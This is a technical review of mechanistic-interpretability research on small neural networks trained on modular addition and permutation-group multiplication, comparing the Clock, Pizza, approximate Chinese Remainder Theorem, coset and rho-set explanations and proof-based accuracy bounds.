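*On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the constant-attention transformer, the ordinary transformer and two plain MLPs. MLP-Add adds the two embeddings before the first layer, while MLP-Concat places them side by side so that each neuron can weight them separately. MLP-Add must produce a disc because its neurons receive only the sum. Constant attention also favors a disc. Ordinary attention is the informative case because it could in principle keep the two numbers separate.

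The group first applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which points vary most. In one cluster from each of the MLP-Add, constant-attention and ordinary-attention designs, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variance, as expected for a disc. In a cluster from MLP-Concat, four directions accounted for about 25% each, as expected for a torus. The ordinary-attention network was a Clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. Its neurons also responded most strongly when $a$ and $b$ were close together, which was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

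One cluster per design is a small sample, so the group trained 703 one-layer networks of each design and recorded the pair $(a,b)$ that activated each neuron most. A neuron with equal phases peaks where $a = b$, and the peaks were concentrated on that line in every design except MLP-Concat. The group compared the designs using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also recalculated Zhong and colleagues' two measures, this time using every combination of inputs and output for gradient symmetricity. The distances below can be compared within a column but not across columns.

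| Designs compared | Where neurons peak | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.10 | 1.27 | 0.75 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Concat | 0.17 | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.29 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

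The last test used topology, the study of properties that survive bending and stretching. The group counted the loops and hollows in each cluster's shape for networks of one, two and three layers, with 100 seeds at each depth. A disc has no loop, a circle has one, and a torus has two loops and encloses a hollow. In the first layer, both attention designs and MLP-Add mostly gave discs, and MLP-Concat gave tori. From the second layer on, the first three gave discs or circles, while MLP-Concat changed directly from a torus to a circle. The method has trouble detecting small holes, and every apparent disc in the logits that the group checked by hand was actually a ring.

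### How much the reply settles

The claim that constant and ordinary attention lead to entirely separate circuits now looks wrong. With ordinary attention, a neuron's two phases nearly always match, although the design doesn't require it, and the released Clock network has the Pizza's disc in its first layer. This is strong evidence about the first layer, from far more networks than anyone had examined before.

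It is weaker evidence that the two designs are the same throughout. The paper describes the two attention designs as close on every measure, but the gradient symmetricity results seem inconsistent with that. The gap between the two designs is about 12% of the gap between MLP-Add and MLP-Concat when measured by where neurons peak, but 58% when measured by gradient symmetricity. The paper does show that the two designs overlap too much for either of Zhong and colleagues' measures to reliably classify a single network, but the average differences between the designs are still statistically significant.

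The difference may lie in the first layer. In ordinary-attention networks, a few neurons there contain a term in $a+b$ as well as the two separate cosines, so attention does perform a little of the multiplication that the Clock requires. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore describe both designs as having Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like terms in later layers and the logits. That may be right, but it doesn't obviously explain why Zhong and colleagues' ordinary network, reduced to one circle, was equally accurate at every value of $a-b$, since a pure Pizza would have failed on nearly opposite pairs.

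Within each design, all 703 networks used the same learning rate and weight decay, but both settings differed between the two attention designs, so the comparison doesn't cover other training settings. The comparison of peaks also assumes that the neurons are simple. It would assign a pair of phases to any neuron, even one in a network that worked in some other way. The assumption may not hold, because Memana found that a network with just one neuron need not settle on a single frequency.

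MLP-Concat is harder to fit into a claim of universality. It produces a torus, while the other three designs produce discs, and it falls at the Clock end of both of Zhong and colleagues' measures. Their contrast between two kinds of logits therefore still holds, but it now separates networks that add their inputs from networks that concatenate them. *On the geometry and topology of representations* unifies all four designs by treating modular addition as a map from a torus to a circle. Some networks keep the whole torus in the first layer and others flatten it into a disc, but the paper puts both in one class because the disc is a linear projection of the torus.

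This is true, but linear projections of the torus are a very broad class. One of them keeps only the coordinates of $a$, producing a circle from which $a+b$ can't be recovered. Flattening the torus into a disc loses less information. With $n = 59$, the torus has 3,481 separate points and the disc has 1,770, because $(a,b)$ and $(b,a)$ land in the same place. This is harmless because order doesn't matter in addition. But pairs in which $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite also crowd around the centre of the disc, which makes some sums more vulnerable to noise. Networks of this kind therefore need several circles that compensate for one another.

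Some later work treats the torus-to-circle account as established. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* uses it to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network fail, and finds that successful attacks concentrate on the frequencies the network uses. This is good evidence that the frequencies matter, but it can't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Both depend on the same frequencies, so we would expect the same attacks to succeed on either.

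The evidence better supports a narrower claim that networks form discs in the first layer of neurons if they add or average their inputs before it, and tori if they give each input its own weights. This claim is also easier to refute, since MLP-Concat networks whose neurons all had matching phases would count against it. Ordinary attention is harder to fit to the claim because its design permits either shape, yet training nearly always produces the disc.

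## One abstract algorithm for modular addition, tested across settings

Each circle gives a network only partial information about the answer, so the network has to combine several circles. McCracken and colleagues argue that all the networks they trained do this by the same method, whether their clusters form discs or tori, and call it the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. They kept these claims almost word for word in the version they presented at NeurIPS 2025.

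### From exact to approximate cosets

The Chinese Remainder Theorem lets us recover a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 has remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Thirteen numbers from 0 to 90 meet the first condition (3, 10, 17, 24, ..., 87) and seven meet the second (10, 23, 36, 49, 62, 75 and 88). Only 10 meets both. There is always exactly one match because 91 is 7 × 13 and these factors have no common divisor greater than 1, so anyone who can add modulo 7 and modulo 13 can also add modulo 91.

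Each of these lists is a coset. A cosine can pick out cosets if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. With $n = 66$ and a frequency of 11,

$$\cos\frac{2\pi \cdot 11a}{66} = \cos\frac{2\pi a}{6},$$

so the value depends only on the remainder of $a$ after division by 6. The eleven numbers 0, 6, 12, …, 60 all give 1. Numbers with remainder 1 or 5 give 0.5, and the rest give negative values, which a ReLU turns into zero.

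With $n = 67$ this no longer works exactly, because 67 is prime. But adding 6 to $a$ still moves the angle by 66/67 of a full turn, which brings it almost back to where it was. The numbers 0, 6 and 12 now give 1, 0.996 and 0.982, and the values fall slowly to 0.59 at 60. McCracken and colleagues call a run like this an approximate coset. To define it, they find the step $d$ that moves the angle by the smallest possible amount and take the set

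$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \ldots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \ldots,\ c + k_2 d\}$$

for some centre $c$ and some number of steps each way. In this example $d$ is 61, which is the same as −6 modulo 67. The cosine is positive at 0 and at sixteen steps in either direction, 33 numbers in all.

In the abstract algorithm, a network uses a random set of frequencies whose size grows with the logarithm of $n$. For each frequency, it has a group of simple neurons whose phases make them respond to different approximate cosets containing the answer. The output layer adds their contributions. According to an accompanying theorem, simple neurons in the first layer fire on an approximate coset containing the right answer, and neurons in later layers fire on linear combinations of approximate cosets.

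This theorem is weaker than it sounds. For example, a simple neuron with $n = 67$, frequency 11 and both phases zero has a positive input for 33 of the 67 pairs whose answer is 0, and that input reaches 2. Its input is also positive for about half of the pairs whose answer is 64, but never exceeds 0.05. Knowing whether the neuron fires therefore tells us almost nothing about the answer, and the useful information is in how strongly it fires. Whereas each remainder in the exact theorem rules candidates out, each neuron in the network adds a little support to many candidates at once, which He and colleagues describe as majority voting.

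McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in their proof that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem's second half follows from its first, because each later layer receives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. So the theorem adds no evidence beyond the finding that neurons are sinusoidal, which has to come from experiments.

### How many frequencies a network needs

The claim about the number of frequencies is riskier. For a network with frequencies $f_1, \ldots, f_m$, McCracken and colleagues model the logit of an answer that is off by $u$ as

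$$\cos\frac{2\pi f_1 u}{n} + \cos\frac{2\pi f_2 u}{n} + \cdots + \cos\frac{2\pi f_m u}{n},$$

the same sum of cosines that Nanda and colleagues had found in their transformer, with equal weights. The right answer scores $m$, the number of frequencies. The margin is the gap between this score and the highest wrong one. If the frequencies are random, the margin exceeds $\delta m$ with probability at least $\rho$ when

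$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For a 95% chance of a margin above a tenth of the maximum score ($\rho = 0.95$, $\delta = 0.1$), the right-hand side is 5.2 for $n = 59$ and 7.1 for $n = 590$. A network therefore needs six frequencies for the first modulus and only eight for the second, which is ten times larger.

The derivation treats the frequencies as a random point in an $m$-dimensional cube and estimates how much of the cube lies too close to points where some wrong answer ties with the right one. It relies on several approximations, including one for the cosine that is poor at large angles, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The last approximation is also conservative. Without it, the derivation gives five frequencies a 98% chance of success at $n = 59$.

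The logarithm itself is better supported. A simple counting argument shows that if the number of frequencies grew much more slowly, some wrong answer would score almost as high as the right one. Suppose a network has $n = 4999$ and uses only two frequencies. Each possible answer has a position on both circles, so we can place the answers on a square grid with 70 × 70 = 4,900 cells. At least two of the 4,999 answers must then share a cell. Shifting the right answer by the difference between those two gives a wrong answer that lies within a seventieth of a turn of the right one on both circles. This wrong answer scores at least 1.99 out of 2, whichever two frequencies the network uses.

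A network can have a tiny margin and still make no errors. One frequency is enough for perfect accuracy in principle, and McCracken and colleagues found networks that used only one, at the edge of the range of settings that worked. The formula gives how many frequencies would be enough for a reasonable margin, but it does not explain why training would stop there, when more frequencies would make the margin larger still.

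To see how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus, they trained transformers with moduli from 7 to 4,013 and MLPs with moduli from 3 to 4,999, including primes, powers of two and numbers with many factors. Logarithmic curves fitted the counts very closely. The networks could easily have used far more frequencies, since 2,499 are available at $n = 4999$ and earlier researchers had found networks that used all of theirs. At $n = 89$ and $n = 91$ the networks used between four and five frequencies on average, close to $\ln n$, which is what the formula gives for $\delta \approx 0.156$ and $\rho = 0.5$. But the formula gives quite different counts for other values of $\delta$ and $\rho$, so the logarithmic growth is better evidence for it than the match at these two moduli.

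Other hyperparameters changed along with the modulus on these curves. From the smallest MLP to the largest, the learning rate fell by a factor of 100 and the weight decay by a factor of 10,000, while the width rose in proportion to $n$. Wider networks tend to use fewer frequencies at the same modulus, so part of the flattening may come from the extra width. Such an effect would have to be very large to make linear growth look logarithmic, but the curves do not isolate the effect of the modulus on the number of frequencies.

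### Replacing neurons with formulas

The template assumes simple neurons, and most of the experiments test that assumption. McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks for each combination of three designs (MLPs, transformers with constant attention, and transformers with ordinary attention) and four widths (from 512 to about 16,000 neurons), all with $n = 59$. They kept only networks with essentially perfect accuracy. For most neurons, a single frequency described the inputs well, and the fit improved in wider networks.

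In an MLP, the input to a first-layer neuron is always some function of $a$ plus some function of $b$. With $n = 59$, these functions could take any 59 values each, or 118 in total. A simple neuron with adjustable heights needs only five numbers (a frequency, two phases and two heights), so a close fit is a real regularity that the architecture doesn't guarantee.

A good fit could still miss small details that the network needs, so the group also replaced the neurons with their fitted formulas and measured accuracy again. They did this for MLPs and both kinds of transformer at depths of one to four layers, with ten learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0025 and weight decays from 0.00000001 to 0.001. They trained ten networks for every combination, each with its own seed and data split. For most combinations, all ten networks stayed at 100% accuracy after the replacement.

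Ten successes at one setting don't rule out a fairly high rate of exceptions there. But results at neighbouring settings mostly agreed over a very wide range, so a common exception would probably have been noticed in at least one of them.

The formulas for deeper layers have more adjustable parameters, because they add up sinusoids at every frequency found in the first layer. With five frequencies, the formula for each neuron has about 20 parameters in an MLP and about 30 in a transformer, where later layers also contain terms in $a + b$. Both counts are small compared with the 3,481 input pairs at $n = 59$, and a neuron in a deep layer could in principle respond differently to each pair.

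These are strong results about sinusoids, but they do not test the comparison with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, because a Clock or a Pizza would also still work after the replacement.

### Other ways of training

All of these networks learned with Adam, a standard optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes). In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained MLPs with two hidden layers of 256 neurons on addition modulo 31, using Adam, eight other optimizers and a method that replaces ordinary gradients with signals from a feedback controller. Every training method that led to grokking produced the same Fourier-based algorithm. Networks trained with some other methods only memorised the training pairs, so the result applies only to networks that generalise.

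The number of neurons that carry out the algorithm varied a great deal. In a layer of 256 neurons trained with Adam, the outgoing weights were spread as unevenly as if 154 neurons contributed equally and the rest contributed nothing. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the gradients so that every neuron in the layer received a learning signal of the same size, this effective number rose to 254. In layers of 2,048 neurons, it rose from 332 to 2,046. Test accuracy was slightly lower with the rescaling, at 97.6% instead of 99.8%.

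How evenly a network spread the work affected its behavior in ways that no one could have predicted from the shared algorithm alone. Networks that spread the work evenly were more robust when the researchers deleted neurons at random. Networks that concentrated it tolerated more deliberate pruning and learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting neurons they had hardly used before.

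The same kind of solution also appears in quite different designs. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports six to eight important frequencies in networks that read their inputs one at a time. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on a broader arithmetic task has a neuron whose input closely matches a theoretical sinusoid of frequency 11, although one neuron is weak evidence about a whole model. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) proves that kernel machines, which have no neurons and predict by comparing new inputs with known examples, can solve modular addition by the same Fourier computation if their features have a suitable repeating structure.

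The kernel result makes the algorithm look more universal, but it also suggests that networks may learn it because of the structure of modular addition rather than because of something about neural networks. If the task favours sinusoids, agreement among networks gives little reason to expect agreement on tasks with less symmetry.

### What varies underneath

In narrow networks, many neurons have a weaker second frequency alongside the main one. These second frequencies fade as the layers get wider, but some neurons in very wide networks follow a cosine at half a whole-number frequency, which earlier theories had excluded. McCracken and colleagues call these fine-tuning neurons. They are rare, but about a quarter of the runs in a very large sample contained some. In one network, deleting a cluster of four such neurons hardly changed the accuracy.

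The phases vary too. In some clusters they form an evenly spaced grid, but this happens only about half the time, and the researchers do not know why. In transformer layers after the first, a neuron may be simple, follow a cosine of $a + b$, or mix the two. With the best settings, nearly all second-layer neurons fit the simple form, but these settings cover only a small part of the tested range.

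The number of frequencies varies most. Some MLPs receive one-hot inputs, so each neuron has a separate weight for each number. With a single hidden layer, such a network uses all $\lfloor n/2 \rfloor$ frequencies (29 for $n = 59$). Adding a second hidden layer, or a trainable embedding that all neurons share, reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues found how to cause this drop but could not explain it, and they suggest that the two kinds of network may differ in some way no one has noticed.

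Networks that use all their frequencies do not fit the template as written, in which the number of frequencies grows with the logarithm of $n$. The paper therefore limits that part of the claim to networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. This limit is reasonable and clearly stated, but it excludes one of the simplest networks that solve the task from the claim of universality.

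### Working networks that would break the template

Modular addition has an easy alternative to sinusoids, which is to add the numbers in the ordinary way and subtract $n$ if the total is too large. Writing $s$ for $a + b$, three ReLU neurons are enough:

$$r = \text{ReLU}(s) - n\left[\text{ReLU}(s - n + 1) - \text{ReLU}(s - n)\right].$$

The bracket is 1 when $s$ is at least $n$ and 0 otherwise. With $n = 59$, adding 40 and 30 gives $s = 70$, the bracket is 12 − 11 = 1, and $r$ is 11. If the network gives each answer $c$ the logit $2cr - c^2$, the highest logit is always at $c = r$. This solution is exact, uses one hidden layer, and contains no sinusoids.

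A ReLU network can do the task without circles, yet training led to circles every time, which makes the experiments more impressive. This may be because an untrained network would have to learn the order of the numbers before it could add in the ordinary way.

The example also shows that the notion of an approximate coset excludes little. When $b$ is 30, the second neuron fires for every $a$ from 29 to 58, which is an unbroken run of numbers and therefore an approximate coset with a step of 1. The definition puts no useful limit on the length of a run, so a run can even include every number. A network that uses a completely different method can therefore have neurons that fire on approximate cosets. The requirement that the neurons be sinusoidal rules out such a network.

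The frequency count also has counterexamples. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (Huang and Li, 2025) proves that two neurons can add any fixed number of inputs exactly if they use a sine instead of a ReLU. Each input contributes an angle, the network adds the angles, and the two neurons give the coordinates of the point on a circle at the summed angle. Such a network needs only one frequency, whatever the modulus. It resembles the Clock, but it has neither the simple neurons nor the growing number of frequencies that the template requires.

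McCracken and colleagues report that they first expected networks with composite moduli to learn the exact Chinese Remainder Theorem, and early results seemed to support this. But they then noticed that networks often learned just one frequency that gave exact cosets, alongside others that did not. They found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron, so they broadened cosets to approximate cosets. Because those networks prompted the change, their agreement with the broader idea does not count as a test of it.

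The paper counts opposite results on exact cosets as support for its account. With $n = 91$, a network following the exact theorem would use frequencies that are multiples of 7 or 13, which are nine of the 45 available. Over 100,000 seeds, MLPs used all 45 about equally often, as they did all 44 with the prime modulus 89. McCracken and colleagues take this as strong evidence that networks do the same thing for both kinds of modulus. With $n = 66$, however, 5,000 networks favoured exact cosets, and the paper calls this strong evidence for the abstract algorithm too, because it suggests that networks tend towards the behaviour the exact theorem describes.

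The template can accommodate both results, so neither supports it much. The difference between the moduli may be real. Since 66 is divisible by 2 and 3, some of its frequencies take only two or three distinct values, and networks that learned these frequencies needed fewer neurons for them. The factors of 91 are larger and save fewer neurons. But the group did not predict this difference.

The link with the Chinese Remainder Theorem is also loose because the number of frequencies comes from the need for a margin and has little to do with the factors of the modulus. The group points out that the exact theorem splits a modulus $n$ into at most about $\log n$ parts, which resembles the number of frequencies, but networks use between four and five frequencies both for 91, which splits into two parts, and for 89, which cannot be split. A closer resemblance is that the theorem needs factors with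 no common divisor, and networks that have learned frequency 2 are less likely to have frequencies 1 or 4, which would favour many of the same wrong answers as frequency 2.

The best-tested part of the claim is that trained networks solve modular addition by summing sinusoids of several frequencies, and that a few frequencies are enough once a network has depth or a trainable embedding. This is narrower than the paper's title suggests, but much stronger than the observation that all the networks add correctly.

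### Why training leads to sinusoids

One theoretical approach that can help explain the agreement is to find the solution with the largest margin for weights of a given size. According to *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026), Depen Morwani and colleagues proved that in this solution each neuron has a single frequency and the neurons together use every frequency. The proof covers sufficiently wide one-hidden-layer networks that have no bias terms, use a squaring activation instead of a ReLU, and are trained on every possible input pair. It also uses an unusual measure of weight size.

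This explains why sinusoids are a good solution, but not how or when a network learns them. Networks can also be accurate long before they resemble the maximum-margin network. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measured how much of the variation in the hidden neurons depends only on $a + b$. The share is 40% in the maximum-margin network. In 20 ReLU networks they trained with $n = 31$, accuracy on unseen pairs had passed 90% by the time the typical share reached about 12%.

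A second approach follows the weights during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* starts from the training data and does not assume that sinusoids matter. Each value of $a$ shifts every $b$ by the same amount to give the answer, so the statistics of the data consist of shifts around a circle. Sine waves keep their shape under such shifts and change only in phase, which means that the equations for different frequencies separate. For one neuron, suppose that a frequency has the same strength $r$ in all three sets of weights (those for $a$, for $b$ and for the output) and that its phases are aligned. Early in training, its strength then follows

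$$\frac{dr}{dt} = Cr^2 - \lambda r,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $C$ depends on the data and the network.

Because of the square, a small lead grows quickly. Take $C = 1$ and no weight decay, and let one frequency start at strength 0.2 and another at 0.1. At time 4.5 the first has reached 2 and the second only 0.18, so the ratio between them has grown from two to eleven. With weight decay, any frequency that starts below $\lambda/C$ shrinks toward zero. He and colleagues call the competition a lottery because the winner depends on which frequency happens to start with the largest strength and the best-aligned phases.

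Neurons start with different random weights, so a wide network ends up with neurons at every frequency. In He and colleagues' experiments with $n = 23$, the 512 neurons covered all eleven frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* proves the stronger result that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single frequency, and that every frequency is equally likely. This agrees with the even spread of frequencies for $n = 89$ and $n = 91$, but not with the results for $n = 66$, where some frequencies were more common.

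These proofs replace the ReLU with a simpler function, usually squaring, but an experiment suggests that the replacement is harmless. He and colleagues trained a network with ReLUs and then swapped in other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares, fourth powers and absolute values, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with cubes or no nonlinearity. The functions that worked all have an even component, a part that gives the same output for x and −x, and the computation depends on that part of the ReLU.

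A proof of this kind covers every modulus and width that satisfies its assumptions, whereas repeated training runs can only limit how common exceptions are among networks like the ones sampled. The proof also shows what the outcome depends on, and therefore which changes might reverse it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* implies, for example, that too much weight decay should stop any frequency from growing. In experiments where 10% of the training labels were wrong, a network without weight decay memorised the whole training set and got the unseen pairs wrong. With a moderate amount, the network generalised and ignored the wrong labels, and with twice that amount it learned nothing. The paper also used the method to predict which frequencies would appear in networks trained on XOR, and then found them.

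The proofs apply mainly to shallow networks with one-hot inputs, small initial weights and complete data. These networks use all their frequencies, whereas networks with depth or trainable embeddings use a logarithmic number. The proofs therefore support the claim about sinusoids much more than the claim about their number.

One possible link comes from *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which studies networks whose inputs contain some frequencies more strongly than others. A network with $n = 20$ and three input frequencies of unequal strength learned them one at a time, strongest first. A trainable embedding might create such inequalities by itself. All neurons read from the same embedding, so a frequency that became stronger there would have an advantage in every neuron, and the neurons would no longer settle on frequencies independently. This would explain why only a few frequencies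 survive in networks with a shared embedding, but nobody has yet derived how many should.

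## Three explanations of networks that multiply group elements

Modular addition is a special case of multiplying elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements to get an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave all the others unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. The integers from 0 to $n-1$ form a group under addition modulo $n$, called a cyclic group. The permutations of five objects form another group, $S_5$, which has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 elements.

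If $x$ and $y$ are two ways of rearranging objects among five places, $xy$ means doing $y$ and then $x$. The order matters. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 takes the object in place 1 to place 3, but doing the swaps in the opposite order takes it to place 2. A network trained on $S_5$, the group of all 120 such rearrangements, receives $x$ and $y$ and must output $xy$, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. In 2023 and 2024, three teams examined nearly identical networks with one hidden layer trained on this task and gave three different explanations of how they work.

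### Multiplying matrices

A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each element $x$ of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements: $\rho(x)\rho(y) = \rho(xy)$. For modular addition, the matrix for $a$ can be a rotation by the angle $2\pi fa/n$, so each frequency $f$ gives a representation. For $S_5$, the obvious choice is the set of 5 × 5 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. They all leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. The vectors perpendicular to it form a four-dimensional space, which contains no smaller nonzero subspace that every permutation maps to itself. A representation that cannot be split any further is called irreducible, or an irrep for short, and this four-dimensional one is the standard irrep. The sign irrep assigns 1 to permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the others. $S_5$ has seven irreps, the largest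 with six dimensions.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks turn $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiply them to get $\rho(xy)$, and give each candidate answer $z$ the logit

$$\text{tr}\,\rho(xyz^{-1}),$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest when $xyz^{-1}$ is the identity, which means that $z = xy$. With the standard irrep, the trace is the number of objects that $xy$ and $z$ move to the same place, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer that differs from it by one swap scores 2. For modular addition, the same formula gives the Clock's cosine, multiplied by two.

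They first analyzed a single network with 128 hidden neurons. The traces of the sign and standard irreps explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and removing the rest did not change the loss. Its input tables used 17 of 120 possible dimensions, the number these two irreps need. The standard matrix for $xy$ accounted for only 11% of the variance in the neurons that used that irrep, but removing it raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

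Chughtai and colleagues then found the same pattern in MLPs and transformers trained on seven groups, with four seeds each. Which irreps the networks learned varied more. Across 50 seeds on $S_5$, most networks used the sign and standard irreps, some used others as well, and none used the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer irreps than MLPs despite having more parameters. The team therefore accepted weak universality and rejected the strong form.

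They showed that the product of the two matrices can be read from the hidden layer, but did not explain how a layer of ReLUs multiplies matrices.

### Comparing cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same design and trained 128 networks on $S_5$ and 100 on $S_6$, the permutations of six objects. The input to each neuron is a number $L(x)$ that depends on $x$ plus a number $R(y)$ that depends on $y$. They found that these numbers took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset of some subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). For example, the 24 permutations in $S_5$ that keep the object in place 5 there form a subgroup. Its cosets include the 24 permutations that move this object to place 1, the 24 that move it to place 2, and so on. More than 99% of the neurons concentrated on cosets to some extent, and most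 did so almost perfectly.

One of their examples is a neuron that helps to check whether $xy$ moves an object from place 5 to place 1. Its inputs depend on an intermediate place $p$:

| Intermediate place $p$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L(x)$ if $x$ moves $p$ to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| $R(y)$ if $y$ moves 5 to $p$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If $y$ moves the object from 5 to 3 and $x$ moves it from 3 to 1, the inputs cancel. They cancel whenever the intermediate places match, which is exactly when $xy$ moves 5 to 1. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and $xy$ does not make this move. A negative sum produces no output, just like a sum of zero, so the network needs further neurons, such as one with all the signs reversed, to distinguish the two. Knowing which of the 25 combinations of starting place and destination occur is enough to identify the permutation without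 multiplying two matrices.

Stander and colleagues tested this by altering the networks. Reversing the sign of $L$ alone reduced accuracy to zero, while reversing both $L$ and $R$ left it at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which responds to positive and negative sums alike, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss. The coset account predicts this improvement, but the matrix account does not.

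Stander and colleagues also argued that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. If a network counts how many of these cosets $xy$ and $z$ have in common, it counts the objects that both permutations move to the same place. This count equals one plus the trace of the standard irrep, so both accounts predict the same pattern of logits. They looked for the matrix product but found it only for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

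### Vectors that the permutations rearrange

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but had missed the geometric structure in how the neurons work together. Projecting the five coordinate axes onto the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep gives five evenly spaced vectors, which are the corners of a four-dimensional counterpart of the tetrahedron. The matrices of the irrep only rearrange these corners. Wu and colleagues call a set of vectors that an irrep rearranges in this way a $\rho$-set.

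In the circuit they found, there is a neuron for every pair of corners $b$ and $b'$. Its activation is

$$\text{ReLU}\left[\,b^\top\rho(x)\,a - a^\top\rho(y)\,b'\,\right],$$

and its output weight for the answer $z$ is $-b^\top\rho(z)\,b'$. The vector $a$ is the same for all the neurons in the circuit. For the standard irrep, $a$ amounts to five numbers $a_1, \ldots, a_5$ that add up to zero. The neuron that checks the move from place $j$ to place $i$ receives $a_p - a_q$, where $x$ moves $p$ to $i$ and $y$ moves $j$ to $q$. If the five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron for the move from 5 to 1 is exactly Stander and colleagues' example. Their account would allow each neuron to have its own five numbers, whereas in Wu and colleagues' circuit all 25 neurons share the same ones.

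The sharing makes it possible to see why the circuit gives the right answer. When the neuron for the move from $j$ to $i$ fires, it lowers the logit of every $z$ that makes this move, relative to the other answers. The right answer loses nothing, because the neurons for its own moves receive zero. For any other $z$, let $q_j$ be the place to which $y$ moves $j$, and let $p_j$ be the place from which $x$ would have to continue to reach the destination that $z$ gives. In total, $z$ loses

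$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} \text{ReLU}\left(a_{p_j} - a_{q_j}\right).$$

The places $p_1, \ldots, p_5$ are all different, and so are $q_1, \ldots, q_5$, so the five differences add up to zero. If the numbers in $a$ are all different and $z$ is wrong, some differences are not zero, so at least one must be positive and the wrong answer loses something. If the numbers in $a$ are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, it loses at least 2.

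The smallest loss is also the same for every $x$ and $y$, because changing the question only reorders the same terms. In an ideal circuit of this kind, the right answer leads by the same amount on all 14,400 questions, so checking one question is enough.

The new account also explains why networks learned the standard four-dimensional irrep of $S_5$ much more often than the other four-dimensional irrep, the standard one multiplied by the sign, which had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. The smallest $\rho$-set of the sign-multiplied irrep has ten vectors instead of five, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons instead of 25. More generally, Wu and colleagues found that how often networks learned each irrep follows the size of its smallest $\rho$-set, not its dimension.

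### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that computes a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy. The bound must hold even if the explanation is wrong. Two simple programs can produce such a bound without any explanation. One always returns 0%, which is a valid bound but useless. The other returns the exact accuracy by running the network on every question, which is slow and becomes impossible when there are too many.

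Their program first builds an idealised network, with the weights the real one would have if it followed the explanation exactly. It then calculates how far the right answer leads the best wrong one in the idealised network. This lead is the same for every question, so the program only has to check one. Next, for each pair $x$ and $y$, it calculates how much the differences between the two networks could reduce the lead at most. If the lead is 10 and the differences can remove at most 6, the real network must be right on that question. If they could remove 12, the question does not count towards the guarantee, although the real network may still answer it correctly. The final bound is the percentage of questions on which the differences cannot wipe out the lead.

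An inaccurate explanation gives a low bound because the idealised network differs a lot from the real one. An explanation that is merely a complicated description of all the weights may give a high bound, but the program will save no time. With the $\rho$-set explanation, the computation grows with the square of the size of the group, compared with the cube for trying every question.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$. Their program took an average of 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. A similar program based on cosets gave a bound of 0% for all 100. The right answer scored highest in that program's idealised networks, but the real networks could differ from them by far more than its lead. The coset account specifies when a neuron's inputs should cancel, but it barely restricts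 them otherwise and leaves out the constants added to the logits. The matrix account alone gave no useful bound either.

### Networks that the explanation does not fit

The bounds from the $\rho$-set program were mostly close to either 100% or 0%, although brute force showed that the networks answered essentially every question correctly. When Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, they found that 45 of the 100 (not the same 45 that had high bounds) departed from the explanation in one of two ways. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons. These networks had a higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum from a sample of its terms, as in numerical integration.

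A failed proof is not in itself evidence of a different mechanism. The 55 networks without either fault had a mean bound of 91.7%. This accounts for almost the entire mean of 50.4% over all 100, so the other 45 must have had bounds close to zero. It also means that about ten of the 55 had bounds below 95%. Those ten may simply have followed the explanation too loosely for the proof to work, without using a different algorithm. Similarly, the coset program's bound of 0% does not refute the coset account, because Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the program's assumptions may have been needlessly pessimistic.

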